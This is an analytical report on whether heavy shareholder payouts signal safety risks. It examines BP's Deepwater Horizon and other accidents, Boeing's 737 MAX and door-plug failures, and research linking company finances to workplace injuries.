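In April 2010 a crew on the Deepwater Horizon, which BP leased from the drilling company Transocean, was sealing BP's Macondo well so that BP could produce oil from it later. The contractor Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom of the well, but the cement failed to hold back the oil and gas. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure, and on 20 April gas surged up to the rig and exploded.

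In 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP paid $10.5 billion in dividends and reported cutting its cash costs by more than $4 billion. The savings covered the whole company, so the total doesn't show whether BP cut anything important at the Macondo well. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, and the rig and its services cost BP about $1 million a day.

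President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk when a safer alternative was available:

| Decision | Made by | Saved time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more of the preferred devices for centring the pipe in the well | BP | Yes |
| Not waiting for cement stability tests or redesigning the cement | Halliburton, perhaps BP | Yes |
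| Not running a log to evaluate the finished cement | BP | Yes |
| Using leftover material to separate drilling mud from seawater | BP | Yes |
| Removing heavy mud before setting the upper cement plug | BP | Unclear |
| Placing that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed | BP | Unclear |
| Not installing extra physical barriers | BP | Yes |
| Not investigating the puzzling pressure test further | BP, perhaps Transocean | Yes |
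| Doing other jobs at the same time, which made the well harder to monitor | Transocean, perhaps BP | Yes |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time on a rig that cost $1 million a day. The commission concluded that, "whether purposeful or not", the decisions had clearly saved the companies a lot of time and money. It saw nothing wrong with choosing a cheaper option that was equally safe, but found that BP had no adequate system for checking that cheaper options were as safe.

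The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, examined the same decisions and said at a public hearing in November 2010 that his team had not yet seen a single instance of a person consciously choosing dollars over safety. He accepted that everyone on an expensive rig thinks about time, but he did not believe that the people on board, who would be the first to die in a blowout, had knowingly traded their own and their friends' lives for money.

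Some details support him. The engineers used only six centring devices because they mistakenly believed that the 15 extra ones flown to the rig were the wrong kind. They sent home the specialists who could have evaluated the cement because they thought the cementing had gone well. That saved about $128,000, a trivial sum for a project already $58 million over budget. An engineer might make the same decision out of error or greed, so we can't infer the motive from a list of decisions that saved time.

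But Bartlit's finding was narrower than some people thought. People under pressure to finish a late job may accept reassuring evidence too easily without seeing it as a choice between money and safety. Bartlit also spoke before the inquiry had finished. In 2014, after a trial, federal judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and attributed several of its decisions mainly to a desire to save time and money.

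Even if Barbier was right about the motive, the dividend doesn't explain it. The $58 million overrun was about 0.5% of what BP paid its shareholders in 2009, and BP would presumably have paid the same dividend if the well had taken another week. The engineers were already over budget on an unfinished well, which would have put them under pressure even at a company that paid no dividends.

### Comparing the three accidents

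The evidence that budget cuts damaged safety is strongest at Texas City. Executives set a numerical target for cuts there, the refinery's leader told them the cuts were too deep, and the cuts affected training and equipment that mattered on the day of the explosion. At Prudhoe Bay the documents also show cuts, but the clearest one affected pipes other than the ones that leaked, and BP's engineers had misjudged the ones that did. At Macondo, investigators found decisions that saved time, but no equivalent order to cut a safety budget.

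In all three cases, the link to payouts is weaker than the link to cost cutting. BP's executives ordered the first 25% cut in 1999, years before the large buybacks, and the second in late 2004, when buybacks were growing quickly. They cut costs again in 2009, when there were no buybacks. BP habitually cut costs, whether cash was short or plentiful. High payouts make the 2004 cut look worse, because BP clearly didn't need the money, but they don't explain why it made similar cuts in leaner years.

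### Payouts since 2010

BP suspended its dividend in June 2010, under heavy political pressure to keep money for the clean-up and for people harmed by the spill. The $2.6 billion in the table for 2010 was paid in March, before the blowout. The Associated Press (2011) reported that BP resumed payments in early 2011 at 7 cents a share, half the earlier level. By then BP estimated the cost of the spill at $40.9 billion, about four times its dividends for 2009. Shareholders therefore lost far more from the accident than BP could have saved by finishing the well quickly.

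BP eventually resumed buybacks and promised shareholders 30% to 40% of its operating cash flow. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and halted buybacks, which it had already reduced from $1.75 billion a quarter to $750 million. Evans (2026) noted in *BP hits skids as share buybacks scrapped* that this was the first halt since 2020. BP kept its dividend at 8.32 cents a share, or about $1.3 billion a quarter.

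BP wanted the money to reduce its net debt of $22.2 billion. A year earlier it had set out to cut its annual costs by $4 billion to $5 billion before 2028, and it now raised that target by up to $1.5 billion, with some of the extra savings to come from selling its lubricants business, according to Rigzone's *BP Halts Share Buybacks* (2026). It also planned to keep investment for the year at the low end of its range, around $13 billion.

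The halt in buybacks doesn't by itself show whether BP is operating safely, though it might reassure someone who treats heavy payouts as a warning sign. BP wasn't buying back shares in the year before Deepwater Horizon either. The cash is now going to lenders, and BP could be catching up on its maintenance or falling further behind while it pays them. If some of the cost cuts did fall on maintenance, the payout share would look lower still. To know which is happening, an outsider would need to know how many inspections were overdue at BP's plants and what the new savings targets left out.

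## What studies of many companies find

Boeing, PG&E and BP attract attention because they had disasters, so their records can't show how often companies with similar payouts stay safe. Studies of hundreds or thousands of companies include the ones where nothing went wrong. They can also test general claims. For example, *Curbing Stock Buybacks Would Strengthen the Economy* (2026), a campaign document from Americans for Financial Reform, lists consumer safety among the things companies aren't paying for when they buy back shares.

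There seems to be no published study of whether companies that buy back more shares injure more workers. Recent research on workplace injuries has looked at other causes. For example, *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Zhang, 2025) examined chief executives' career backgrounds, distracted shareholders and whether top management included a senior lawyer. The closest evidence comes from studies that link injuries to debt, cash flow and profit forecasts, and from others that link buybacks to investment and jobs.

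Most of the safety studies measure injuries because nobody has good figures for safety spending. Companies generally don't track this spending, according to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016).

### Injuries and a shortage of money

Cohn and Wardlaw matched a federal survey of injuries at individual workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Their sample covers about 25,000 workplaces and 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. The average workplace reported about four injuries per 100 workers a year, most of which needed more than first aid.

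They then compared the same workplace in different years, adjusting for trends in its industry and state. When the parent company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher.

Debt may only be a symptom, since bad managers can run up debts and also let a factory become dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

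- In 2004, Congress temporarily cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home from 35% to 5.25%, which made more cash available to companies with such profits.
- When credit markets seized up in 2007, companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when the owner gained cash and rose when it lost cash, relative to similar workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%.

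Those percentages are extrapolations. After the tax cut, injuries at the affected workplaces fell by only about 2.4% relative to the others, and the 8.7% estimate assumes a cash gain more than three times as large as the actual one. The oil test relies on only 19 companies. In the credit crisis test, injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis. The effect is probably real, because three unrelated events are unlikely to show effects in the same direction by chance, but its size is uncertain.

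*The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), an earlier draft, explains why safety might suffer first. Contracts oblige a company to pay its lenders, suppliers and staff, but its commitment to safety is mostly implicit. Holding fewer safety meetings or keeping an old machine for another year also disrupts the company's plans less than closing a production line.

Cohn and Wardlaw's 2016 study comes closest to testing payouts directly because its main analysis accounts for dividends, though it didn't test buybacks. Companies whose dividends were one standard deviation higher had about 2% fewer injuries. The link disappeared for serious injuries and in alternative models that used the number of injuries instead of the rate. Cohn and Wardlaw treat dividends as a sign that a company isn't short of money, so the result doesn't mean that dividends protect workers,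 but it also doesn't support the idea that high dividends are a warning sign.

Not all the evidence on debt agrees. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study had a small sample and didn't track the same workplaces over time. It also counted violations found by inspectors, and a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

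### Pressure to meet a forecast

Stock analysts forecast large companies' earnings per share every quarter, and investors can punish a company severely for falling short. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel wanted to know whether managers who strain to avoid such a miss put workers at risk.

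One study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011. It compared companies that met the earnings forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents with all the others. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second.

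That is a difference of 15% before adjusting for other factors. After adjustment, it ranges from 5% to 15%, and Caskey and Ozel summarize it as roughly 12%. Some sources give a range of 10% to 15%, which seems to come from a remark by Ozel in a press release that ISHN's *Study* (2017) reproduces.

The extra injuries might come from cuts in discretionary spending and from higher output per worker. Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where either had occurred. The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injuries was weaker where an injury is likely to cause managers more trouble: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts.

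The main weakness is that researchers can't see which companies strained to meet the forecast. A steady business may meet it without special effort. The comparison group also includes companies that narrowly missed, whose managers were presumably under just as much pressure. The evidence that managers cut safety budgets is indirect, because it comes from total discretionary spending.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern in pollution. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin.

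Managers can also use buybacks to reach an earnings forecast. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, give the example of a company with a billion shares that is about to report earnings of $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. Spending $600 million on its own shares, at $60 each, would raise earnings per share to $3.01.

Almeida and colleagues separated the effect of buybacks from the effect of poor growth prospects by comparing companies that would miss the earnings-per-share forecast by a cent without a buyback with companies that would beat it by a cent. The two groups should have much the same prospects, but the first is noticeably more likely to buy back shares. The researchers started with about 385,000 quarterly company records from 1988 to 2010 and concentrated on companies very close to the forecast.

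Over the next year, companies that would have just missed the forecast cut capital spending by about 10% of the sample average, employment by 5% and research by 3%, compared with companies that would have just beaten it. They also ran down their cash, but their borrowing did not clearly change. The cuts came mainly from companies that mentioned earnings per share in the documents that disclose executive pay to shareholders before annual meetings.

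This is the best statistical evidence that buybacks can take money from other uses, and it is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies pay out only what is left after investment. It applies only to buybacks that companies make to reach a forecast, but these may not be rare. Companies just below the forecast accounted for 37% of all the money spent on buybacks in the sample, though some of them would have bought shares anyway. A more important limitation for safety is that nobody knows whether the lost capital spending would have bought safety equipment, such as a relief valve, or something unrelated, such as a new head office.

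In a follow-up study, *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (2026), Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues used census data on individual plants. They found that incentives to make this kind of buyback lowered productivity, partly because companies invested less in better technology and partly because they divided resources badly among their plants. An underfunded refinery could fit that description, but the study measured productivity, not safety.

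### Buybacks in general

Iyer and colleagues used a large database of listed companies from 1990 to 2019 to compare those that bought back shares with those that didn't. On average, companies that bought back shares didn't hire less or pay less, and they scored better on ratings of how they treat employees and the environment. This suggests that buybacks don't usually harm workers. Companies that bought back shares were also no more likely to run short of cash, even after a sudden, severe fall in sales.

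This comparison can mislead because companies that choose to buy back shares tend to be doing well. A profitable company can afford both buybacks and good working conditions, so it may look better than a struggling competitor even if its buybacks did some harm. Research based on such ratings has also produced conflicting results.

Other broad studies have found no damage either. *Corporate Share Repurchase Policies and Labor Share*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found no evidence that buybacks reduce the share of income that companies pay to workers. The researchers got the same result when they looked at changes in buybacks around earnings announcements, an approach close to that of Almeida and colleagues. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about jobs, because a company that cuts its workforce and its output together can leave the workers' share unchanged.

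Research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared countries and found that investment rose after governments legalised buybacks. The increases were at least twice as large in countries where companies had more cash or more difficulty raising money. That fits the view that buybacks move money to better uses, though the countries may also have changed other financial rules around the same time.

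These results are compatible. Iyer and colleagues averaged over every kind of buyback, including many by companies with more cash than they could use. Almeida and colleagues isolated the buybacks that managers seem to have made to reach a numerical target. Buybacks could be harmless on average even if that group leads to cuts. An outsider who sees only the total spent on buybacks can't tell which ones belong to that group.

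### Payouts and distress are different signals

Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise when companies run short of money. Such companies seldom make large buybacks, which weakens the case for treating heavy payouts as a sign of danger. Almeida and colleagues found that companies that had trouble raising money showed little or no jump in buybacks just below the forecast, and no significant cuts to jobs or investment afterwards.

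Signs of financial distress include rising debt, falling cash flow and loans that will soon come due. Companies that make heavy payouts are usually financially healthy. Boeing in 2018 and BP in 2004 had plenty of cash, so both would have passed a check for distress. If finances could affect safety only through a shortage of money, a large buyback would be mildly reassuring.

But payouts can help create the shortage. The average company in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had debts equal to 23% of its assets. If a company with $10 billion of assets and $2.3 billion of debt borrowed another $2 billion to buy its own shares, its debt would rise to 43% of its assets. By their estimate, it would then have about 5% more injuries the following year, assuming the debt itself causes the increase. If it used $2 billion of spare cash instead, its debt would rise to only 29% of its remaining assets, and injuries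 would rise by about 1.5%. An outsider may therefore learn more from how a company pays for a buyback than from how large the buyback is.

Companies can also keep making payouts after money becomes scarce. Huang, a finance researcher at the University of Illinois, studied companies that had set the size of their buyback programmes before the 2008 financial crisis. These companies cut investment by 7% to 15%, yet still bought back an average of 84% of the shares they had planned to. An outsider would see buybacks continuing while investment fell, and the combination seems more worrying than either alone. Dividends could follow the same pattern, since boards try so hard to protect them.

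Pressure to hit a target, which even a rich company can face, may matter more than payouts or financial distress. Michaels (2025), who ran the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, from 2009 to early 2017, recalls that DuPont cut costs and let its safety programme deteriorate while activist shareholders were pressing it for higher profits. This is one official's account of one company, but companies that left the stock market provide broader evidence.

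In a private equity buyout, unlike a share buyback, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compares workplace injuries at listed companies in the four years before and the four years after buyouts that took place between 1997 and 2007. It matches each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

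Injuries fell by 11% to 15% relative to those other workplaces. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Safety inspectors also became less likely to find violations, so injuries probably did fall rather than just go unreported. Since buyouts normally add a lot of debt, Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier work suggests that injuries should have risen. Injuries did fall less after buyouts that used more debt, but something else more than offset the effect of the debt.

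Injuries may have fallen after buyouts because managers no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. They fell most at companies that many analysts had followed, whose investors traded often, or whose accounts suggested that managers had been inflating earnings. Buyouts of companies that were already private showed no clear improvement. But executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had also monitored operations more closely and focused on the core business, and the researchers call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative. Private equity firms may also prefer to buy companies whose problems they think they can fix.

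Outsiders who watch a company closely may improve its safety, even if quarterly targets sometimes damage it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analyst coverage invest more in safety and are more likely to include safety in chief executives' pay contracts. Zhang found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted.

Pressure to meet a forecast would also be a weak warning sign for any one company. A 12% difference means, for example, 4.0 injuries per 100 workers instead of about 3.6, and a workplace's injury rate can easily change by more than that from one year to the next. Many companies meet or narrowly beat their forecasts, and most are presumably not neglecting safety. The cost target at Texas City was internal, so an outsider couldn't have found it by comparing BP's earnings with analysts' forecasts.

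### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

None of these injury studies shows whether the same forces lead to explosions and crashes. In a 2012 breakdown of American workplace injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw give, fires and explosions caused only 0.23%, while sprains, strains and tears made up 38%. A company could prevent many of those sprains, strains and tears without inspecting its pipes.

Differences between industries also show how little the injury rate reveals about the risk of a disaster. These are some of the averages in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample:

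| Industry | Injuries per 100 workers a year |
|---|---|
| Sweets and soft drinks | 8.3 |
| Transport | 7.7 |
| Retail | 4.0 |
| Aircraft | 2.4 |
| Petroleum and natural gas | 2.4 |
| Chemicals | 2.0 |

By this measure, making soft drinks is more than three times as dangerous as producing oil. Soft drink workers may well be injured more often, but the measure leaves out the risk of disasters such as an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It also leaves out harm to aircraft passengers and families living near pipelines. BP and PG&E made a related mistake when they judged safety by employees' injuries.

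Disasters are difficult to study directly because they are rare. Suppose that one workplace in 10,000 has a disaster each year, and that heavy payouts double the risk. If a sample the size of Cohn and Wardlaw's, about 44,000 yearly records, were split evenly between heavy payers and other companies, researchers would expect about four disasters among the heavy payers and two among the others. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. The same sample probably includes hundreds of thousands of ordinary injuries, which is why researchers can detect differences of a few percent in those.

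None of the three injury studies has data from after 2011, the last year for which OSHA collected the records that Caskey and Ozel used, so they don't cover the years of Boeing's largest buybacks. Cohn and Wardlaw also left out regulated utilities, as did Almeida and colleagues, and Caskey and Ozel left out regulated companies, so a business like PG&E's gas network falls outside all three samples.

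Some of the studies that Cohn and Wardlaw cite cover events closer to disasters. In 1990 Nancy Rose found that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have serious accidents. Georges Dionne and colleagues confirmed this in 1997, and found some evidence that debt mattered too, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. Other researchers have linked debt to deaths in Chinese coal mines and to product recalls. All of these studies are about companies with thin profits or heavy debts, and none tests whether accidents are more common at companies that pay a lot to their shareholders.

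## Whether payouts could have warned outsiders in advance

Anyone can check what the companies' annual reports showed just before each accident. One simple rule is to flag any company whose payouts exceeded 90% of its operating cash flow for three years running. The table applies this rule as of the last full year for which each company had published figures before the accident.

| Accident | Latest full year | Payout share that year | Above 90% for three years? |
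|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City explosion, March 2005 | 2004 | 58% | No |
| Prudhoe Bay leak, March 2006 | 2005 | 71% | No |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 | 2009 | 38% | No |
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | 2017 | 95% | Yes |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | 2018 | 84% | No |
| Boeing door-plug blowout, January 2024 | 2022 | 0% | No |

The rule would have flagged Boeing in early 2017, a few weeks before the FAA certified the 737 MAX and more than a year and a half before the Lion Air crash. But it would have stopped flagging Boeing in early 2019, weeks before the second crash, because the payout share for 2018 fell to 84%. Boeing paid out more dollars that year than ever before, but its operating cash flow grew faster.

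A 90% threshold for payouts as a share of operating cash flow would not have flagged PG&E. Its parent company paid $1 billion in dividends in 2017, far below that threshold. By the time of the Camp Fire in November 2018, PG&E had paid no dividends for eleven months.

Even the correct warning about Boeing would have been hard to use, because it would not have pointed to flight software or any other part of the business.

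### Who objected at the time

Before the crashes, financial commentators mostly treated Boeing's payouts as a sign of strength. In April 2018, *Airbus Is Building Gliders While Boeing Floats On Cash* (Bryant, 2018) reported that Boeing had returned $44 billion to shareholders in five years, about nine times as much as Airbus. Bryant put the cash Boeing had generated since the start of 2013 at $39 billion, so by his own figures the company was paying out more than it brought in. But he described Boeing as "firing on all cylinders" and worried instead about Airbus, because dozens of its new aircraft were standing around without engines.

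Investors seem to have agreed. Boeing's share price reached a record on 1 March 2019, at 6.7 times its January 2013 level, according to The American Prospect.

A writer for The Stranger (2024), a Seattle newspaper, recalls complaining about Boeing's buybacks in 2017. The Everett Herald reported that year that Boeing planned to lay off hundreds of engineers while its executives promised shareholders more cash and much higher profits. By his account, the writer objected that Boeing was spending money on its shares that should have gone to workers and new aircraft. Lazonick's 2015 criticism of buybacks in general was also about jobs and innovation. Both men raised concerns that later critics thought important, but neither was predicting a crash.

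After the crashes, Dan Catchpole, who wrote the Everett Herald report, returned to the subject in *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* (Catchpole, 2020), quoting several analysts who blame a culture that put shareholders first. By then the cause was much easier to see. In August 2019, Ford (2019) argued in the Financial Times that Boeing had saved money by not designing a new aircraft and had put some of the savings into buybacks. He estimated that buybacks since 2013 had raised Boeing's 2018 earnings per share by 20% to 25%. Outsiders could have made a similar estimate from the 2017 accounts, before the first crash.

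The analyst Richard Aboulafia came closer to an early warning, but it wasn't about payouts. In *April 2019 Letter*, Aboulafia (2019) wrote that he had been describing a rift between Boeing's managers and engineers since 2002, and that it became "toxic" while Boeing was developing the MAX. He thought this rift was the most likely explanation for the bad software. He rejected the idea that Boeing had been short of money, calling the research budget "quite adequate", and he considered six years a generous time to update an existing aircraft. Regular readers of his letters would have had reason to worry about how Boeing treated bad news from engineers, whatever it was paying shareholders.

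Outsiders could miss the pattern even after both crashes. In May 2019, a columnist compared Boeing's troubles with earlier ones, such as the battery fires on the 787. In January 2020, he wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing sacrificed quality on the altar of shareholder value* (2020) that the May column was the one from 2019 he most wished he could take back. Boeing's payouts before the crashes were already public when he wrote each piece.

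### An illustrative calculation

A warning sign is less useful the more often it appears at companies that stay safe. As an invented example, suppose there are 200 hazardous firms, such as refiners and pipeline operators, and 4 of them will have a disaster within five years. Three of those 4 make heavy payouts, as do 60% of the other 196. Three of the 4 have a documented backlog of safety work, compared with 10% of the others.

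| Firms with this sign | Will have a disaster | Will not | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 4 | 196 | 2.0% |
| Heavy payouts | 3 | 117.6 | 2.5% |
| Documented backlog | 3 | 19.6 | 13.3% |
| Both, if independent | 2.25 | 11.8 | 16.1% |

The fractional firm counts are averages. The risk in each row is the share of firms with that sign that will have a disaster, so for heavy payouts it is 3 divided by 120.6.

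Heavy payouts are a weak warning sign because they are only 1.25 times as common at failing firms as at safe ones (75% against 60%), whereas a backlog is 7.5 times as common. A regulator who inspected every heavy payer would visit about 121 of the 200 firms to find three of the four dangerous ones. Inspecting every firm with a backlog would find the same number in about 23 visits.

Firms with both signs have a risk of about 16%, but the payouts add only about three percentage points to the estimate based on the backlog alone. Requiring both signs would also miss some dangerous firms that outsiders could have identified from the backlog alone.

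That calculation assumes the signs are independent, meaning that within each group, heavy payers are no more likely than other firms to have a backlog. But the signs may be linked. If the same bonus scheme encourages managers to buy back shares and postpone repairs, firms with a backlog will tend to be heavy payers too. In the extreme case, where every firm with a backlog also makes heavy payouts, the risk for firms with both signs is 13.3%, the same as for all firms with a backlog, so looking at payouts adds nothing.

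Even at a 16% risk, about five out of six flagged firms would have no disaster in the five years. That risk could still be a good reason to inspect them, since an inspection costs little compared with an explosion, but it would be poor grounds for accusing any one of them of neglect.

The assumption that 60% of safe firms make heavy payouts is plausible for large American companies. According to Brookings (2016), 454 members of the S&P 500 together paid out 86% of their profits from 2004 to 2013.

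### Peers that paid as much, or more

A better test is to compare the companies that had disasters with their competitors. These are payout shares over several years combined:

| Company | Years | Payout share |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 2013–2018 | 87% |
| Airbus | 2013–2018 | 44% |
| ExxonMobil | 2007–2009 | 73% |
| BP | 2007–2009 | 43% |
| Chevron | 2007–2009 | at least 34% |

The Airbus share comes from the company's *Unaudited Condensed IFRS Consolidated Financial Information* (2015) for 2013 and 2014, its *Financial Statements 2016* for 2015 and 2016, and its *Unaudited Condensed IFRS Consolidated Financial Information* (2021) for 2017 and 2018.

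Boeing paid out about twice as large a share of its operating cash flow as Airbus did, which fits the critics' account. But the figures for single years are erratic. In 2013 Boeing paid out 52% and Airbus 130%, because Airbus spent €1.9 billion on buybacks while its operations brought in only €1.8 billion. Airbus's share also rose from 23% in 2017 to 52% in 2018, although its payouts grew by only about a sixth, because a €2.5 billion contribution to its pension plans reduced its operating cash flow. Without that contribution, the 2018 share would have been 25%.

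*Boeing and Airbus* (2019), from the trade publication Aviation Strategy, called the contrast between the two companies misleading. It argued that both were paying shareholders about as much as they could, and that Airbus had less to pay because it generated much less cash. Its Airbus figures wrongly omit the 2013 buyback. They also show a dividend of €4.0 billion for 2012, which is probably a misprint, since it is more than eight times what Airbus paid the next year.

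The argument still holds after the corrections. Airbus, like Boeing, gave shareholders most of the cash it had left after investment. Excluding the securities it bought and sold, it had about €9.2 billion left from 2013 to 2018 and paid out €8.2 billion, or 89%. Boeing's payout share was higher partly because its business was more profitable and needed to reinvest less of its cash, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for a difference in priorities.

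Among the oil companies, an investor who treated high payouts as a warning in early 2010 would have worried about ExxonMobil rather than BP. In the three years before Deepwater Horizon, ExxonMobil paid out a much larger share of its cash than BP did. The 73% in the table understates ExxonMobil's share, because the company's *2009 Financial & Operating Review* adds the proceeds of asset sales to operating cash flow. In 2009 alone, ExxonMobil paid out 97% of the operating cash flow reported in its SEC filing, while BP paid out 38% of its own.

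ExxonMobil's 97% figure has a fairly harmless explanation. Oil and gas prices had collapsed, and the operating cash flow of the major American energy producers fell by 41% in 2009, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. ExxonMobil cut its buybacks by almost half, but its cash flow fell even faster. It covered the difference largely by drawing down its cash from $31.4 billion to $10.7 billion, and still spent slightly more on investment and exploration than the year before.

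None of this proves that ExxonMobil was well run. It reported its lowest injury rates ever for 2009, but also eight deaths among employees and contractors, and injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Still, it had no accident on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in the years that followed.

Chevron's figures looked very much like BP's. According to Chevron's *2009 Annual Report* (2010), it bought back no shares in 2009 and paid out 27% of its operating cash flow in dividends. Its operating and administrative costs fell by $4.2 billion that year, about as much as BP said it had saved. Cheaper fuel and transport accounted for $1.4 billion of the drop, so that part did not come from spending less on safety. An outsider with only these totals could not have told which company was about to have a disaster. Chevron's payout share in the table is a minimum because the report doesn't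 give its buybacks for the first eight months of 2007.

Utilities are harder to compare in this way because careful and neglectful ones can both pay steady dividends while raising money for new equipment, as PG&E did. An outsider could not distinguish them by either payout share or net payout.

If "heavy" means a payout share above two-thirds over several years, Boeing is the only heavy payer among the three companies with disasters, and ExxonMobil is the only one among the three peers. Heavy payouts would then be equally common in both groups and have no value as a warning. The stricter 90% rule does better, since it flags Boeing and none of the peers. But with only six companies, all chosen because they are well known or easy to compare, the answer depends on the threshold. These cases don't support the generous assumption that three-quarters of failing firms are heavy payers.

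### The door plug and the problem of delay

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off, though nobody died. The FAA then grounded aircraft of this type, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about two months before the accident.

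In 2023, Boeing had not paid a dividend since early 2020, and Common Dreams (2024) dates its last buybacks to 2019. By any measure of current payouts, the company should have looked safer that year than at any time in the previous decade.

Critics reply that the damage came earlier. The ABC 17 News opinion article *How Boeing lost its way* says Boeing squeezed its workers and suppliers to reward shareholders, which worked well in the short run but left both groups with too few resources. This is possible, because a company that drives away experienced mechanics can't replace their knowledge as soon as it stops buying back shares, and a supplier that has put off buying better tools needs time to catch up.

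Delays like this are normal, because the danger depends on how much neglect has built up rather than on this year's budget. Suppose a company stops maintaining its pipes, and the chance of a serious accident is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and so on. It has an 86% chance of getting through five years without one, and about a 50% chance of getting through eleven. By then the company may have a new board, payout policy or owner. At Texas City, Amoco had begun cutting maintenance about thirteen years before the explosion, and BP's large buybacks came only near the end of that period.

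Design flaws can exist just as long before they cause an accident. When a Boeing test pilot struggled with the MAX's software in a simulator in November 2012, Boeing was not buying back shares. Aboulafia puts its payout share for that year at 19%, compared with 99% three years later.

An outsider could allow for the delay by looking at payouts over the past ten years, but a company would then stay under suspicion long after it had changed its behaviour. The theory would also be very difficult to disprove, because an accident could be blamed on payouts from any point in the decade. Boeing's recent history also offers other explanations. The company lost a lot of money after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, when many experienced workers left. The studies of workplace injuries suggest that a shortage of cash is itself a danger, and Boeing was much shorter of cash in 2023 than in 2018.

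Earlier payouts contributed to that shortage. In the first nine months of 2019, Boeing paid shareholders $6.4 billion while its free cash flow was negative, and its debt rose by $10.7 billion, according to Aviation Strategy (2019). If it had stopped its payouts at the start of the year, it could have borrowed less than half as much. This links payouts to later trouble more specifically than a general decline in culture does, though it still doesn't explain the missing bolts.

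Delay also makes it expensive for investors to act on a warning. In February 2016, soon after Boeing reported its payouts for 2015, its shares cost as little as $109. They peaked at $446 just before the second crash, and Aboulafia wrote in April 2019, with the MAX grounded, that they were still at $375 to $380. Someone who sold in 2016 because of the 99% payout share would have been right to worry but missed the chance to more than triple their money. Insurers and safety regulators don't have this problem, since their concern is the accident itself.

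### Which measure would work best?

Outsiders can measure payouts in several ways, and the ones that are easiest to calculate are mostly the least informative. This ranking goes from most to least useful:

| Measure | Could outsiders calculate it in time? | How it does in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts beside a known backlog | Rarely, because backlogs are usually internal | Fits Texas City and PG&E's trees, but outsiders learned of both backlogs afterwards |
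| Payouts funded by debt | Yes, from the cash flow statement | Shows little at Boeing before the crashes and a lot in 2019 |
| Payouts rising while maintenance falls | Only where a regulator publishes maintenance spending | Misses Texas City, where maintenance spending was rising |
| Payout share | Yes | Flags Boeing before the first crash, misses BP and PG&E |
| Total payouts | Yes | Mostly shows which companies are biggest |

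Total payouts rank last because they don't account for company size. ExxonMobil paid its shareholders $43.8 billion in 2008, more than three times what Boeing paid in its record year. The payout share corrects for size, but it changes with oil prices and pension contributions as well as with decisions about how much to pay shareholders.

Payouts funded by debt rank second mainly because of the research linking debt to injuries. This measure would not have given much warning about Boeing's 737 MAX, because the company's debt rose by only $3.9 billion from 2013 to 2018 in Aviation Strategy's table, about 7% of what it paid out. The measure would also flag many healthy utilities, which borrow to build new equipment while paying dividends, so an outsider would have to check whether debt was growing faster than the business.

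Comparing payouts with maintenance spending has limited value as a warning. BP's maintenance budgets were rising before both the Texas City explosion and the Alaskan leaks. The comparison would work only if companies reported planned maintenance separately from emergency repairs, and most publish neither figure. With reliable figures at the time, outsiders might have used it to spot a case like PG&E's gas business.

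Comparing payouts with a known backlog is the best measure, mostly because of the information about the backlog. Someone with a reliable list of a refinery's overdue inspections would already know most of what they needed to know. The payouts would add only that the company could have afforded the work. In April 2010, outsiders had similar information about BP, because official reports had described years of underfunded maintenance at Texas City. Those reports gave much better grounds for concern than a payout share of 38%, though they were about refineries and contained little about offshore drilling.

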